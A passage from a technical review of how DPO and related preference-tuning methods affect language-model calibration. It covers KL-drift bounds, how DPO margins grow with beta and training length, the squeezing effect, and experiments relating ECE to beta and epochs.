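Researchers on calibration knew about this sensitivity before anyone applied ECE to preference tuning. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, illustrate it with a case almost identical to the first test above, and credit the observation to earlier work. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, trace it to the way ECE weights errors. For a yes-or-no prediction $v$, such as the probability that answer A is right, and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, they write

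$$\text{ECE} = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w(v)\,(y - v)\big]$$

where $w$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1. One allowed choice is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above it. With all predictions at exactly 0.5 this function has nothing to separate, but once they move to 0.49 and 0.51 it separates them completely.

Nearly all published ECE figures are computed by sorting answers into bins, which only moves the jump to the bin edges. Błasiok and colleagues note that in the test case, with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, binned ECE is 0 if the number of equal-width bins is odd and about 0.5 if it is even. An even number puts an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups. They also cite two studies of real classifiers in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. It is therefore worth recomputing ECE with other bins before attributing a difference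 between two checkpoints of the same run to training.

### What a limit on drift does guarantee

Average confidence cannot jump in this way, because the probability of the top answer to any question changes by at most the total variation distance. Average confidence therefore changes by at most the average of $\sqrt{K/2}$. In the 0.60 example, the limits for the three values of β are 0.05, 0.36 and 0.47, and the actual changes are 0.05, 0.32 and 0.39. The average excess of confidence over accuracy can grow by at most that limit plus any loss of accuracy.

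Accuracy has no such limit, because a tiny shift can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied. If each question in the first test case had shifted by 0.01 towards the wrong answer, accuracy would have fallen from 50% to zero.

Small drift also limits how many new confident errors can appear. Raising an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.95 takes at least 0.33 nats of drift on that question, however many other answers there are. If the average drift over the test questions is 0.01 nats, at most 3% of them can have an answer that rises from 0.60 or below to 0.95 or above. The limit is much looser for answers that start out more likely, since going from 0.90 to 0.95 can take as little as 0.017 nats.

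Some calibration measures respond smoothly to drift. Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change to a model's predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. If tuning changes the predictions by 0.01 on average, this distance can rise by at most 0.01. In the first test case, the reference model is perfectly calibrated and the tuned model's predictions differ from it by 0.01 on average, so the tuned model's distance is at most 0.01. ECE is never smaller than this distance, so a low exact ECE is still good evidence of calibration, but a high one may come from small differences between predictions.

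No one can compute the distance exactly from predictions and outcomes alone, but smooth calibration error approximates it. It uses the same formula as ECE but restricts $w$ to functions with a slope of at most 1, so $w$ cannot switch suddenly from −1 to +1. Gopalan and Hu prove that smooth calibration error changes by at most twice the average change in the predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, a drift of $K$ nats on every question can therefore raise it by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, or 0.02 in the test case.

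These guarantees hold only if the outcome being predicted stays the same before and after tuning. Whether A is the right answer doesn't depend on the model, but whether the model's top answer is right can change when the model does. In the first test case, even a smooth measure would jump if applied to the top answer, because an answer that is right every time at a confidence of 0.51 has a gap of 0.49 under any reasonable measure. Scoring each option's probability separately avoids this problem.

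For researchers who want to keep binned ECE, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all bin edges by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. With ten equal bins, a binned ECE of 0.05 would then mean the model is within 0.15 of perfect calibration. The added width makes the method too coarse to detect small changes unless the bins are narrow, and narrow bins need many test questions.

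The limit on the change in average confidence is tight at low drift but weak at the drift seen in some real training runs. A drift of 0.005 nats on each test question keeps the change below 0.05, while a drift of 0.5 nats allows a change of up to 0.5. Two of Kruzhilov's DPO runs exceeded 0.5 nats per token, though that drift was measured on whole responses and the runs used very small values of β.

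### Drift on the answer and drift on the response

All the limits above concern drift in the distribution over answers. Training runs usually report drift over whole responses, which include the wording, length and layout. If it is possible to read the answer off the response, the total divides into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{response}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{answer}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{wording} \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

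The second part is never negative, so drift over the whole response is at least as large as drift over the answer. Low drift over whole responses therefore limits how much the answers to the same prompts can have changed, but high drift gives almost no information about how much they changed.

Suppose a 200-token response drifts by 100 nats in total from a reference model that gave answer A a probability of 0.60 and answer B 0.40. The choice of answer can account for at most 0.92 nats, which is the drift from moving all the probability to B. At least 99 nats come from how the response is written. Two models could therefore have the same total drift but very different calibration, if one kept the reference model's answer probabilities and the other became certain of A.

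Tightening the KL budget helps only when the budget becomes very small. A limit of one nat per 200-token response allows just 0.005 nats per token, yet one nat is about twice what it takes to raise the probability of A from 0.60 to 1. The KL penalty is the same for a nat of change in style as for a nat of change in confidence, and the reward determines which change outweighs the penalty. Lovén and colleagues similarly note that the penalty constrains how far the model's outputs diverge but not how accurate its reported confidence is.

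Preference data can push a model strongly towards a particular style. Yamamoto and Kawahara paired a correct reference answer with the model's own response to the same question, and always marked the model's response as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones only in style, such as length or phrasing. Yamamoto and Kawahara treat the DPO margin Δ as the sum of a factual part and a style part, and assume the style part is common to all pairs. Under this assumption, every pair pushes the model towards the preferred style, but only about a third also teach it a fact.

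Their remedy is to reverse the preference on the factually correct pairs and weight those pairs so that the style gradients cancel at the start of training. This modified version improved accuracy on their data, while standard DPO did not. The result supports the claim that much of the training signal was about style, but they did not measure how many nats of the drift came from style and how many from fact. Their data also came from a model that already knew much of the material, so style's share may be lower in ordinary preference datasets.

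### Drift on training prompts and on test questions

The KL term in the RLHF objective averages over the training prompts, most of which are chat requests. Low drift on chat requests does not guarantee low drift on exam questions, so it does not guarantee a small calibration loss on exam questions either.

Even when the training data include some exam questions, a small average drift can hide a large drift on them. Suppose exam questions make up 1% of the prompts, and the model drifts by 0.45 nats on each of them and not at all on the rest. The reported average is then 0.0045 nats, about the same as in the β = 1 row of the table. But the model's confidence on the exam questions could have risen from 0.60 to 0.99, giving the same 0.39 calibration gap as at β = 0.05.

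For multiple-choice tests, measuring the relevant drift takes little extra compute. A researcher already needs the tuned model's probabilities for the option letters to compute ECE. Running the reference model on the same questions and comparing its probabilities with the tuned model's gives the drift needed to calculate the limits on confidence. It would also show whether two runs with the same reported KL budget changed their answers by the same amount.

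### Fixed and moving reference models

Some training pipelines run preference tuning in several rounds and replace the reference model after each one. Lovén and colleagues argue that this removes the protection a fixed reference provides. Their paper is mainly about AI agents that must report their confidence before a supervisor approves an action. They prove that, when some tasks exceed the agent's reliable competence, no agent can be maximally helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. They make their argument about the KL penalty in the discussion section and do not formally prove it.

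With a fixed reference, the closed-form optimum does not change, so β limits how far the model can move however long training lasts. Lovén and colleagues argue that if the reference is calibrated, a strong enough penalty bounds the loss of calibration. Their example of a calibrated reference is a pre-trained base model, but developers normally use an SFT model as the reference.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's limit on drift is the gain in average reward divided by β. By Pinsker's inequality, average confidence can therefore change by at most √(reward gain / (2β)). In the 0.60 example, this limit is 0.07 at β = 1, where the actual change is 0.05, and 0.56 at β = 0.1, where the actual change is 0.32. A fixed reference therefore limits the calibration loss, but at common values of β the limit can still allow severe overconfidence.

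If each round instead starts from the result of the previous one, the changes accumulate. With the same reward in every round and training to convergence each time, the model after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{n\, r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. This is the optimum of a single round with β divided by $n$. Ten rounds at β = 1 raise confidence in the example from 0.60 to 0.92, exactly as one round at β = 0.1 would, and twenty rounds raise it to 0.99. The penalty slows the loss of calibration without preventing it, which is how Lovén and colleagues describe the case of a moving reference.

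A developer could easily miss this by looking only at the drift reported for each round. In the example, no round moves the model more than about 0.005 nats from that round's reference, and the ten figures sum to only 0.03 nats, but the final model is 0.26 nats from the original. Summing the KL divergences from each round doesn't give the total, so a developer has to keep the original reference model and measure against it.

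The formula covers only the case in which each round shifts the model in the same direction by the same amount, and real pipelines may not follow it. Developers often collect new comparisons between rounds, and if the new reward no longer favours A, confidence in A stops rising. A reward that tracks correctness could correct earlier overconfidence. Lovén and colleagues leave the full analysis of a moving reference open.

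## How DPO margins grow with each training step

A single pair of responses is enough to work out how far a DPO run gets in a given number of steps, because the loss depends on the pair only through βΔ. The closed-form optimum and the limits on drift don't show how far the run gets.

### A gradient that never reaches zero

The loss for one pair is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$. Its derivative with respect to the margin is

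$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\frac{\beta\, e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being better. It shrinks as the margin grows but is positive at every finite margin. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.01 at a margin of 46 nats. Gradient descent on this pair therefore keeps widening the margin as long as training runs, although each step adds less than the one before.

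### The growth law for one pair

A small step of gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient of Δ, by an amount proportional to $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. With very small steps the margin changes smoothly:

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = k\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, and $k$ is the squared length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive this kind of equation for a family of preference losses. In their result for DPO, $k$ is the squared distance between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. When those gradients are nearly equal, $k$ is small and the margin grows slowly.

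If $k$ stays constant, the equation has an exact solution. Writing $u = \beta\Delta$ turns it into $(1 + e^u)\,du = k\beta^2\,dt$, and integrating from $u = 0$ gives

$$u + e^u - 1 = k\beta^2 t$$

Early in training $u$ is small, the left side is about $2u$, and the margin is about $k\beta t/2$. It grows in a straight line, faster for a larger β. Late in training the exponential dominates and the margin is about $\ln(k\beta^2 t)/\beta$, which grows with the logarithm of time. Solving the equation numerically gives these margins in nats:

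| $kt$ | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 22 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 46 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 69 | 41 |

The order of the margins reverses between the second and fourth rows. The margin at β = 0.1 passes the one at 0.2 when $kt$ is about 430, and the margin at 0.05 becomes the largest at about 1,720. After that, each tenfold increase in training adds roughly 46 nats at β = 0.05 but only 12 at β = 0.2, so extra training widens margins most when β is small.

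The table's main simplification is that it treats $k$ as constant. This is exactly true if both responses are single tokens and training directly adjusts their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. In a real network, $k$ changes as the weights move. Kruzhilov found that gradients grew during training in most runs with a small β, which would make those margins grow faster than the table suggests. $kt$ also has no fixed conversion to epochs. The table shows the order of events but can't predict the margin of a particular run.

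### Two opposite claims about β

Most work on DPO assumes that a low β permits more drift. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, argues that a high β causes excessive drift and that a low β leaves gradients too weak to learn from. The growth law is compatible with both claims, but at different stages of training.

For any given amount of training, one value of β produces the largest margin. Setting the derivative of Δ with respect to β to zero in the growth law gives $\beta\Delta = 2$, and therefore

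$$\beta_{\text{largest margin}} \approx \frac{2.9}{\sqrt{kt}}$$

Training four times as long halves the β at which the margin peaks. At $kt = 100$ the peak is at β = 0.29, so a higher β widens the margin across the usual range, as Chai argues. By $kt = 10{,}000$ the peak has fallen to β = 0.029, and a higher β narrows the margin across that same range.

Chai's argument starts from the gradient at a margin near zero, where it has size β/2, and the experiments also stayed early in training. They used about 300 preference pairs and 120 steps of four pairs each, so the model saw each pair fewer than two times on average. Of three fixed values, β = 0.2 did best in comparisons by a language-model judge, as expected if the models trained at 0.05 and 0.1 had not yet moved far. But Chai reports win rates and not the drift at each fixed β, so the experiments do not test the claim directly. Chai's method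 also raises β when drift exceeds a target, which can lower drift only if a higher β restrains the model.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes the two effects in terms of update size. A larger β strengthens the update while the margin is negative and can weaken it once the margin is positive. According to the formula, the weakening begins only when $\beta\Delta$ exceeds 1.28, where the model gives the preferred response a 78% chance of winning the comparison. A margin of 30 nats is past that point for β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the gradient there falls from 0.0091 at β = 0.05 to 0.0005 at β = 0.2. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same double effect for a related loss that divides log-probabilities by response length.

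Kruzhilov models the end of training differently, by assuming that a pair stops moving once its gradient falls below some tolerance τ. The final margin is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau$$

When β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance τ from the start and the model never moves. As β increases further, the margin rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then declines. In a finer sweep of β with plain gradient descent, both the average margin and the drift followed this pattern. There τ was about 0.0006, so the peak was near β = 0.003, and at values of 0.01 and above a larger β reduced drift. The sweep supports the usual reading of β for runs long enough to settle, but a much shorter run would have its peak at a larger β.

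### What Adam changes

The early handicap of a small β is weaker under Adam and its variant AdamW, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient. Kruzhilov writes the update with β taken out of the gradient averages:

$$\text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

where η is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ is the running average of the gradient, $\hat{v}$ is the running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default. When ε/β is negligible, β no longer affects the size of the step. Kruzhilov estimates that the two terms in the denominator become equal at a β of about $10^{-5}$ at the start of one run and below $10^{-6}$ at the start of another. Ordinary values of 0.01 to 0.2 are thousands of times higher. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, the model learned clearly at β = 0.001 and stayed close to its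 reference at $10^{-6}$.

Adam also changes how margins grow late in training. With only one training pair and an optimiser that fully rescaled every step, the margin would grow linearly at the same rate for every β. With many pairs, β still matters because it determines how quickly a well-separated pair loses influence relative to the others. At β = 0.05, the gradient signal from a pair with a margin of 30 nats is 36% as strong as that from a pair with zero margin, compared with 0.5% at β = 0.2. Adam should therefore remove most of the early slowdown caused by a small β, while the small β keeps widening the margins of pairs that the model already separates well. This agrees with Huang and colleagues, who found that smaller β gave wider margins on test questions after a single epoch.

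### When the preferred response also loses probability

A wider margin does not require the preferred response to become more likely. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways for Δ to grow: both responses can gain probability with the preferred one gaining faster, both can lose with the rejected one losing faster, or the rejected one can fall while the preferred one holds steady or rises. For DPO, the outcome depends on the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $g_w$ and $g_l$:

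$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_w) = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

The preferred response loses probability whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The overlap is 1.6, so the preferred response's log-probability falls at a relative rate of 0.6 and the rejected one's falls at 2.4. The margin grows at 1.8, so the preferred response loses one nat for every three nats of margin gained.

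*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the preferred response becomes less probable while the loss steadily falls. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) observed this when training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The margin kept increasing while the preferred response's log-probability fell below its value under the reference model. (The "calibration" in the method's name refers to the scale of the implicit reward, not to confidence in answers.) *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected responses both became much less likely on test data too, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs.

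### How probability moves to favoured tokens

If both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Ren and Sutherland attribute much of this shift to the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent reduces that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. They call this the squeezing effect.

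Take four tokens, and suppose training pushes down only D, which is already unlikely. With a step size of 1 on the logits, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Before | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

D started with a probability of only 0.01, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which training never targeted. The calculation is the same whether or not A is the right answer. If A was right on 60% of such questions, raising its probability this way is the kind of sharpening that causes overconfidence.

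Ren and Sutherland expect the effect to be strong when the rejected responses are unlikely under the model, as they often are when people or other models wrote them. To check this, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response for 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the preferred response, the rejected response and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. But the summed log-probability of the tokens that the model ranked highest at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. This sum increases only if the model becomes more certain of its top choices, so it measures sharpening directly.

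They also tested the supposed cause by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely. During DPO, the top choices then gained probability more slowly and other responses lost it more slowly, as the squeezing account predicts. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified model, with fixed features and a softmax, and reports that several of the simplified model's predictions also hold in real fine-tuning.

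The four-token example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred response. At the first position where two responses differ, both follow the same text, so the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token except the two that appear there. If each logit could move independently, A and B would keep their ratio at that position. Later tokens follow different text, so their pushes do not cancel in this way. Squeezing should therefore act mainly on later tokens, or through weights that many tokens and prompts share. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes and a sequence of tokens are included.

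Shared weights can also cause DPO to raise the probability of unexpected tokens. *Unintentional Unalignment* trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses and found that the preferred token could still lose much of its probability. If the logits moved independently, the preferred token's probability would always rise. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often had the opposite meaning. DPO can therefore lower or raise the probability of a model's top choice, and only raising it produces the usual overconfidence.

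### From training pairs to factual questions

Widening margins can harm calibration on test questions only if the change spreads beyond the training pairs. Ren and Sutherland describe the effect of one training example on another prompt as a product of three factors: the push from the training example, the similarity between the two prompts' gradients, and the model's current probabilities on the other prompt. In their experiments, training strongly affected rephrased versions of the trained responses. They don't measure how much DPO on chat data changes answers to unrelated factual questions. The DPO loss has no term to limit such changes.

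Huang and colleagues propose a theorem to bridge this gap. It considers a preference pair about a fact that the reference model does not know, so that both responses start with roughly equal, low probability. Theorem 1 states that gradient descent drives Δ to infinity, and that the first-token margin follows. (The first-token margin is the gap between the two largest logits at the first token of an answer. As it grows, the model becomes nearly certain of that token.)

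The claim that Δ diverges holds for a single pair, whether or not the model knows the fact. It follows from the non-zero gradient derived above, and by the growth law, the divergence is only logarithmic under plain gradient descent. With several pairs, the claim can fail because their gradients can cancel at finite margins. The proof misses this case because it considers only saturated probabilities and infinite margins as ways for the gradient to vanish.

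The step from Δ to the first-token margin does not follow. If both responses begin with the same word, Δ can grow through later words without changing the first token's logits. If both responses lose probability but the rejected one loses it faster, Δ can go to infinity while two other tokens remain tied as the most likely. The theorem's explanation for the growth, that the model scales up its final logits, also contradicts the theorem's assumption for one-token responses. If the two tokens start with equal logits, multiplying all logits by the same number leaves them equal, and Δ stays at zero.

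Even a repaired theorem would apply only to the pairs in the training data. Huang and colleagues also claim that ECE must rise if first-token margins grow without limit while the model's knowledge stays the same. This is reasonable if the margins grow on the test questions, since a model that is certain of every answer and right 45% of the time has an ECE of 0.55. But the theorem doesn't show that they do, and the appendix proof the paper cites for the ECE claim is for a different result about a decoding method.

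Their comparison of two datasets shows that margins on the training pairs can be only loosely connected to calibration on factual questions. They trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, in a separate run with the same settings, on 3,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Training margins peaked at 36.7 with UltraFeedback and 9.0 with HH-RLHF. The UltraFeedback model made fewer confident errors on the factual test questions, 1,630 against 1,718, though its ECE was slightly higher, at 0.377 against 0.362. Showing that preference tuning widens margins on factual questions therefore requires measuring margins on those questions.

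### Losses and labels with a finite optimum

With DPO's logistic loss, the margin has no stopping point when all the labels for a pair agree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if everyone prefers one response, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability at any β. Earlier limits on drift, such as the reward gain divided by β, do not bound it here because the implicit reward has no limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is more robust because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

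Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's gradient is zero at $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Above that margin, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the margin. For one pair with constant $k$, the margin at time $t$ is $(1 - e^{-2kt})/(2\beta)$. A smaller β gives a wider margin at every stage, so IPO has no reversal like the one in the DPO table. Kruzhilov notes that IPO's first steps become larger as β shrinks, while DPO's become smaller.

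Mixed labels give DPO a finite optimum too, at the raters' log-odds divided by β. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and the data contain both labels in those proportions, the average gradient is $\beta(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.7)$, which is zero at that margin. The optimal margins at β = 0.1 are:

| Share preferring A | DPO (nats) | IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
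| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

A finite margin can still be far too wide for calibration. In a two-answer question, a margin of 5 nats would raise a confidence of 0.60 to 0.996. A finite target can also leave preferences unlearned. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$, the trained model still finds that response more probable when the IPO loss is zero.

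Preference datasets may have too few labels per pair to show that raters disagree. If each rater has an 80% chance of preferring A, three raters will all choose A slightly more than half the time, and a single label can't show disagreement at all. Conservative DPO, a variant, accounts for this hidden disagreement in the loss by assuming that a fixed fraction of labels are wrong. With that fraction at 10% and β = 0.1, the margin settles at 22 nats.

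Opposite labels on similar pairs can have a comparable effect in ordinary DPO. While the model responds to two such pairs in the same way, their gradients oppose each other and both margins stay finite. If further epochs let the model memorise the pairs separately, each margin can again grow without limit. One could test this by tracking the training pairs whose labels contradict those of most similar pairs and checking whether their margins turn positive only in later epochs.

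## DPO experiments that vary β and the number of epochs

The growth law implies that longer DPO training widens margins and that a smaller β eventually widens them more. Two experiments tested whether calibration follows the same pattern, one on preference labels and one on factual questions. In both, ECE rose with more training, and the rise was larger at a smaller β. Neither experiment reports the KL divergence of its runs, so the results relate calibration to β and training length but not to drift from the reference model.

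### Calibration on preference labels

In the earlier experiment, from 2023, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and measured ECE throughout. ECE rose during training, but less at larger β. The paper shows smoothed curves and gives no ECE values in its text, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

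They also replaced the usual KL penalty with forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and three α-divergences. Values of β are only comparable within one divergence, because the same β can constrain a model very differently under another. In standard DPO, the implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but under forward KL it is $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If β = 0.1 and the preferred response keeps its reference probability, then to reach a 90% modelled chance that the preferred response wins, the rejected one's log-probability must fall by 22 nats under the usual penalty but only 3.1 nats under forward KL.

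The experiment measured the model's calibration when predicting which of two responses the rater preferred. With the usual penalty, the model was right on 67% of the pairs in this dataset, so it would have an ECE of about 0.33 if it were certain about every pair. DPO trains directly on this kind of comparison, so overfitting can make the model overconfident about new pairs without changing how it answers factual questions.

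Wang and colleagues present the curves as support for their theorem that a small divergence limits the change in ECE, but the curves plot ECE against training steps, not measured divergence. A larger β probably reduced the divergence, but the experiment doesn't show by how much, or whether two runs with equal divergence would have had equal ECE.

### A β sweep on factual questions

Huang and colleagues measured calibration on factual questions. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which also served as the reference model, and trained it for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three values of β. An epoch took 187 steps of about 16 pairs each. The test set combined 12,509 questions from PopQA, which draws on Wikidata, with 9,758 from TriviaQA.

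| Model | ECE | Accuracy | First-token margin | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.357 | 47.8% | 3.61 | 1,615 |
| β = 0.20 | 0.370 | 47.4% | 3.79 | 1,595 |
| β = 0.10 | 0.377 | 47.2% | 3.90 | 1,630 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.389 | 46.8% | 4.07 | 1,701 |

ECE rose by 0.013, 0.020 and 0.032 at successively smaller values of β. Each halving of β multiplied the increase in ECE by about 1.6, and the growth in the first-token margin by a similar factor. At the closed-form optimum, halving β would have doubled the shift in log-odds. The smaller effect on ECE could be explained by the fact that probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the first-token margin has no upper limit. It is more likely that one epoch was too short for the runs at small β to reach their optimum.

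The paper gives one result for each β, with no repeat runs to show chance variation. With 22,267 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.3 percentage points, so the accuracy differences between neighbouring values of β could be noise. The ECE differences are somewhat larger, and ECE, accuracy and the first-token margin all worsen in the same order. The count of confident errors departs from this pattern at β = 0.20, where it fell slightly while ECE rose.

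A fourfold change in β moved ECE by 0.019, which is small compared with the starting model's ECE of 0.357. Changing the preference data from UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF moved ECE by almost as much, 0.015.

Huang and colleagues repeated the sweep with a modified loss that stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once βΔ reaches a ceiling. ECE was then 0.362 at all three values of β, and the first-token margin was 3.69. They conclude that the cap makes calibration independent of β. But the cap alone doesn't explain this result, because a fixed ceiling on βΔ lets Δ grow four times as large at β = 0.05 as at β = 0.20.

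### Ten epochs on the same pairs

Huang and colleagues also trained the Mistral model on the 3,000 pairs for ten epochs, apparently at their default β of 0.10. They report results at six checkpoints. The table adds the average rise in ECE per epoch since the previous checkpoint and an estimate of the model's average confidence:

| Epoch | ECE | Rise per epoch | Accuracy | Estimated average confidence | First-token margin |
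|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | | 47.6% | 75.8% | 3.61 |
| 2 | 0.301 | 0.019 | 47.2% | 77.3% | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.324 | 0.023 | 46.8% | 79.2% | 3.92 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.015 | 45.8% | 81.2% | 4.12 |
| 8 | 0.391 | 0.012 | 43.8% | 82.9% | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.010 | 42.9% | 83.9% | 4.51 |

ECE rose at every checkpoint, by an average of 0.014 per epoch, but rose more slowly after the third epoch. Growth in the first-token margin also slowed, from about 0.16 per epoch over the first three epochs to 0.07 over the last two. This fits the growth law, under which each additional step widens margins less than the one before.

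The number of confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first epoch to 2,409 after the eighth, then fell to 2,137 after the tenth, even though ECE and the first-token margin were still rising. A developer who tracked only confident errors would have thought that calibration was improving by the end.

### Sharpening and lost accuracy

ECE can rise because confidence goes up or because accuracy goes down. When a model is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula make no difference, and

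$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The average confidence values in the table are estimates, calculated by adding ECE to accuracy. This assumes that the models are overconfident in every bin, which is reasonable because Huang and colleagues' plots show that instruction-tuned models are overconfident across the range of probabilities. If some bins were underconfident, the true averages would be lower.

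Between the first and tenth epochs, average confidence rose by 8.1 percentage points and accuracy fell by 4.7, which together account for the 12.8-point rise in ECE. If the whole rise in confidence counts as sharpening, about five eighths of the rise in ECE came from sharpening and the rest came from lower accuracy.

Sharpening accounted for most of the rise in ECE early in training, but for only about half of it later. From epoch 1 to epoch 3, ECE rose by 4.2 points, 3.4 of them from sharpening. From epoch 5 to epoch 10, it rose by 5.6 points, with 2.7 from sharpening and 2.9 from lost accuracy. By then, sharpening added only about half a point per epoch, while accuracy kept falling at roughly the same rate as before or slightly faster.

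By the same calculation, sharpening accounts for about 70% of the rise in ECE at each of the three values of β in the one-epoch sweep. These shares are rough because the accuracy figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, but they suggest that a smaller β increased both kinds of damage by similar proportions.

Huang and colleagues also trained the same starting model for one epoch with SimPO, a preference loss that has no reference model. ECE reached 0.390, almost the same as with DPO at β = 0.05, but this rise came mostly from a fall in accuracy, to 45.4%. Lost accuracy accounts for about 2.4 of the 3.3 points by which ECE rose, and sharpening for the other 0.9. A temperature correction could undo much of the damage from DPO at β = 0.05, but it would not restore the accuracy lost with SimPO.

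DPO often makes models worse when training runs too long. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes how the training loss can keep improving while the model's responses stop improving or become worse than the initial model's. The ten-epoch run mainly damaged factual recall. Accuracy on MMLU was only 0.9 points below the paper's baseline.

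The model also seems to have kept some internal information about which answers were right. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its hidden states to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. They measured the classifiers' performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Near the last layer, AUROC was 0.80 after ten epochs of DPO, compared with 0.81 for the baseline, even though the output probabilities had become less reliable.

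### The run with capped margins

Huang and colleagues ran the same ten epochs with the capped loss:

| Epoch | ECE | Accuracy | Estimated average confidence | First-token margin | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 47.6% | 75.5% | 3.60 | 1,591 |
| 2 | 0.285 | 47.6% | 76.1% | 3.68 | 1,605 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 47.5% | 76.6% | 3.71 | 1,612 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 47.5% | 77.3% | 3.74 | 1,610 |
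| 8 | 0.332 | 47.6% | 80.8% | 3.78 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 0.363 | 47.6% | 83.9% | 3.77 | 1,480 |

At epoch 10, the capped model's ECE was 0.047 lower than standard DPO's, but both models had an estimated average confidence of 83.9%. The difference in ECE came entirely from accuracy, which stayed at 47.6% with the cap but fell to 42.9% under standard DPO. At epoch 5, the capped model's average confidence was 3.9 points lower than standard DPO's. The cap therefore seems to have delayed the rise in confidence without preventing it.

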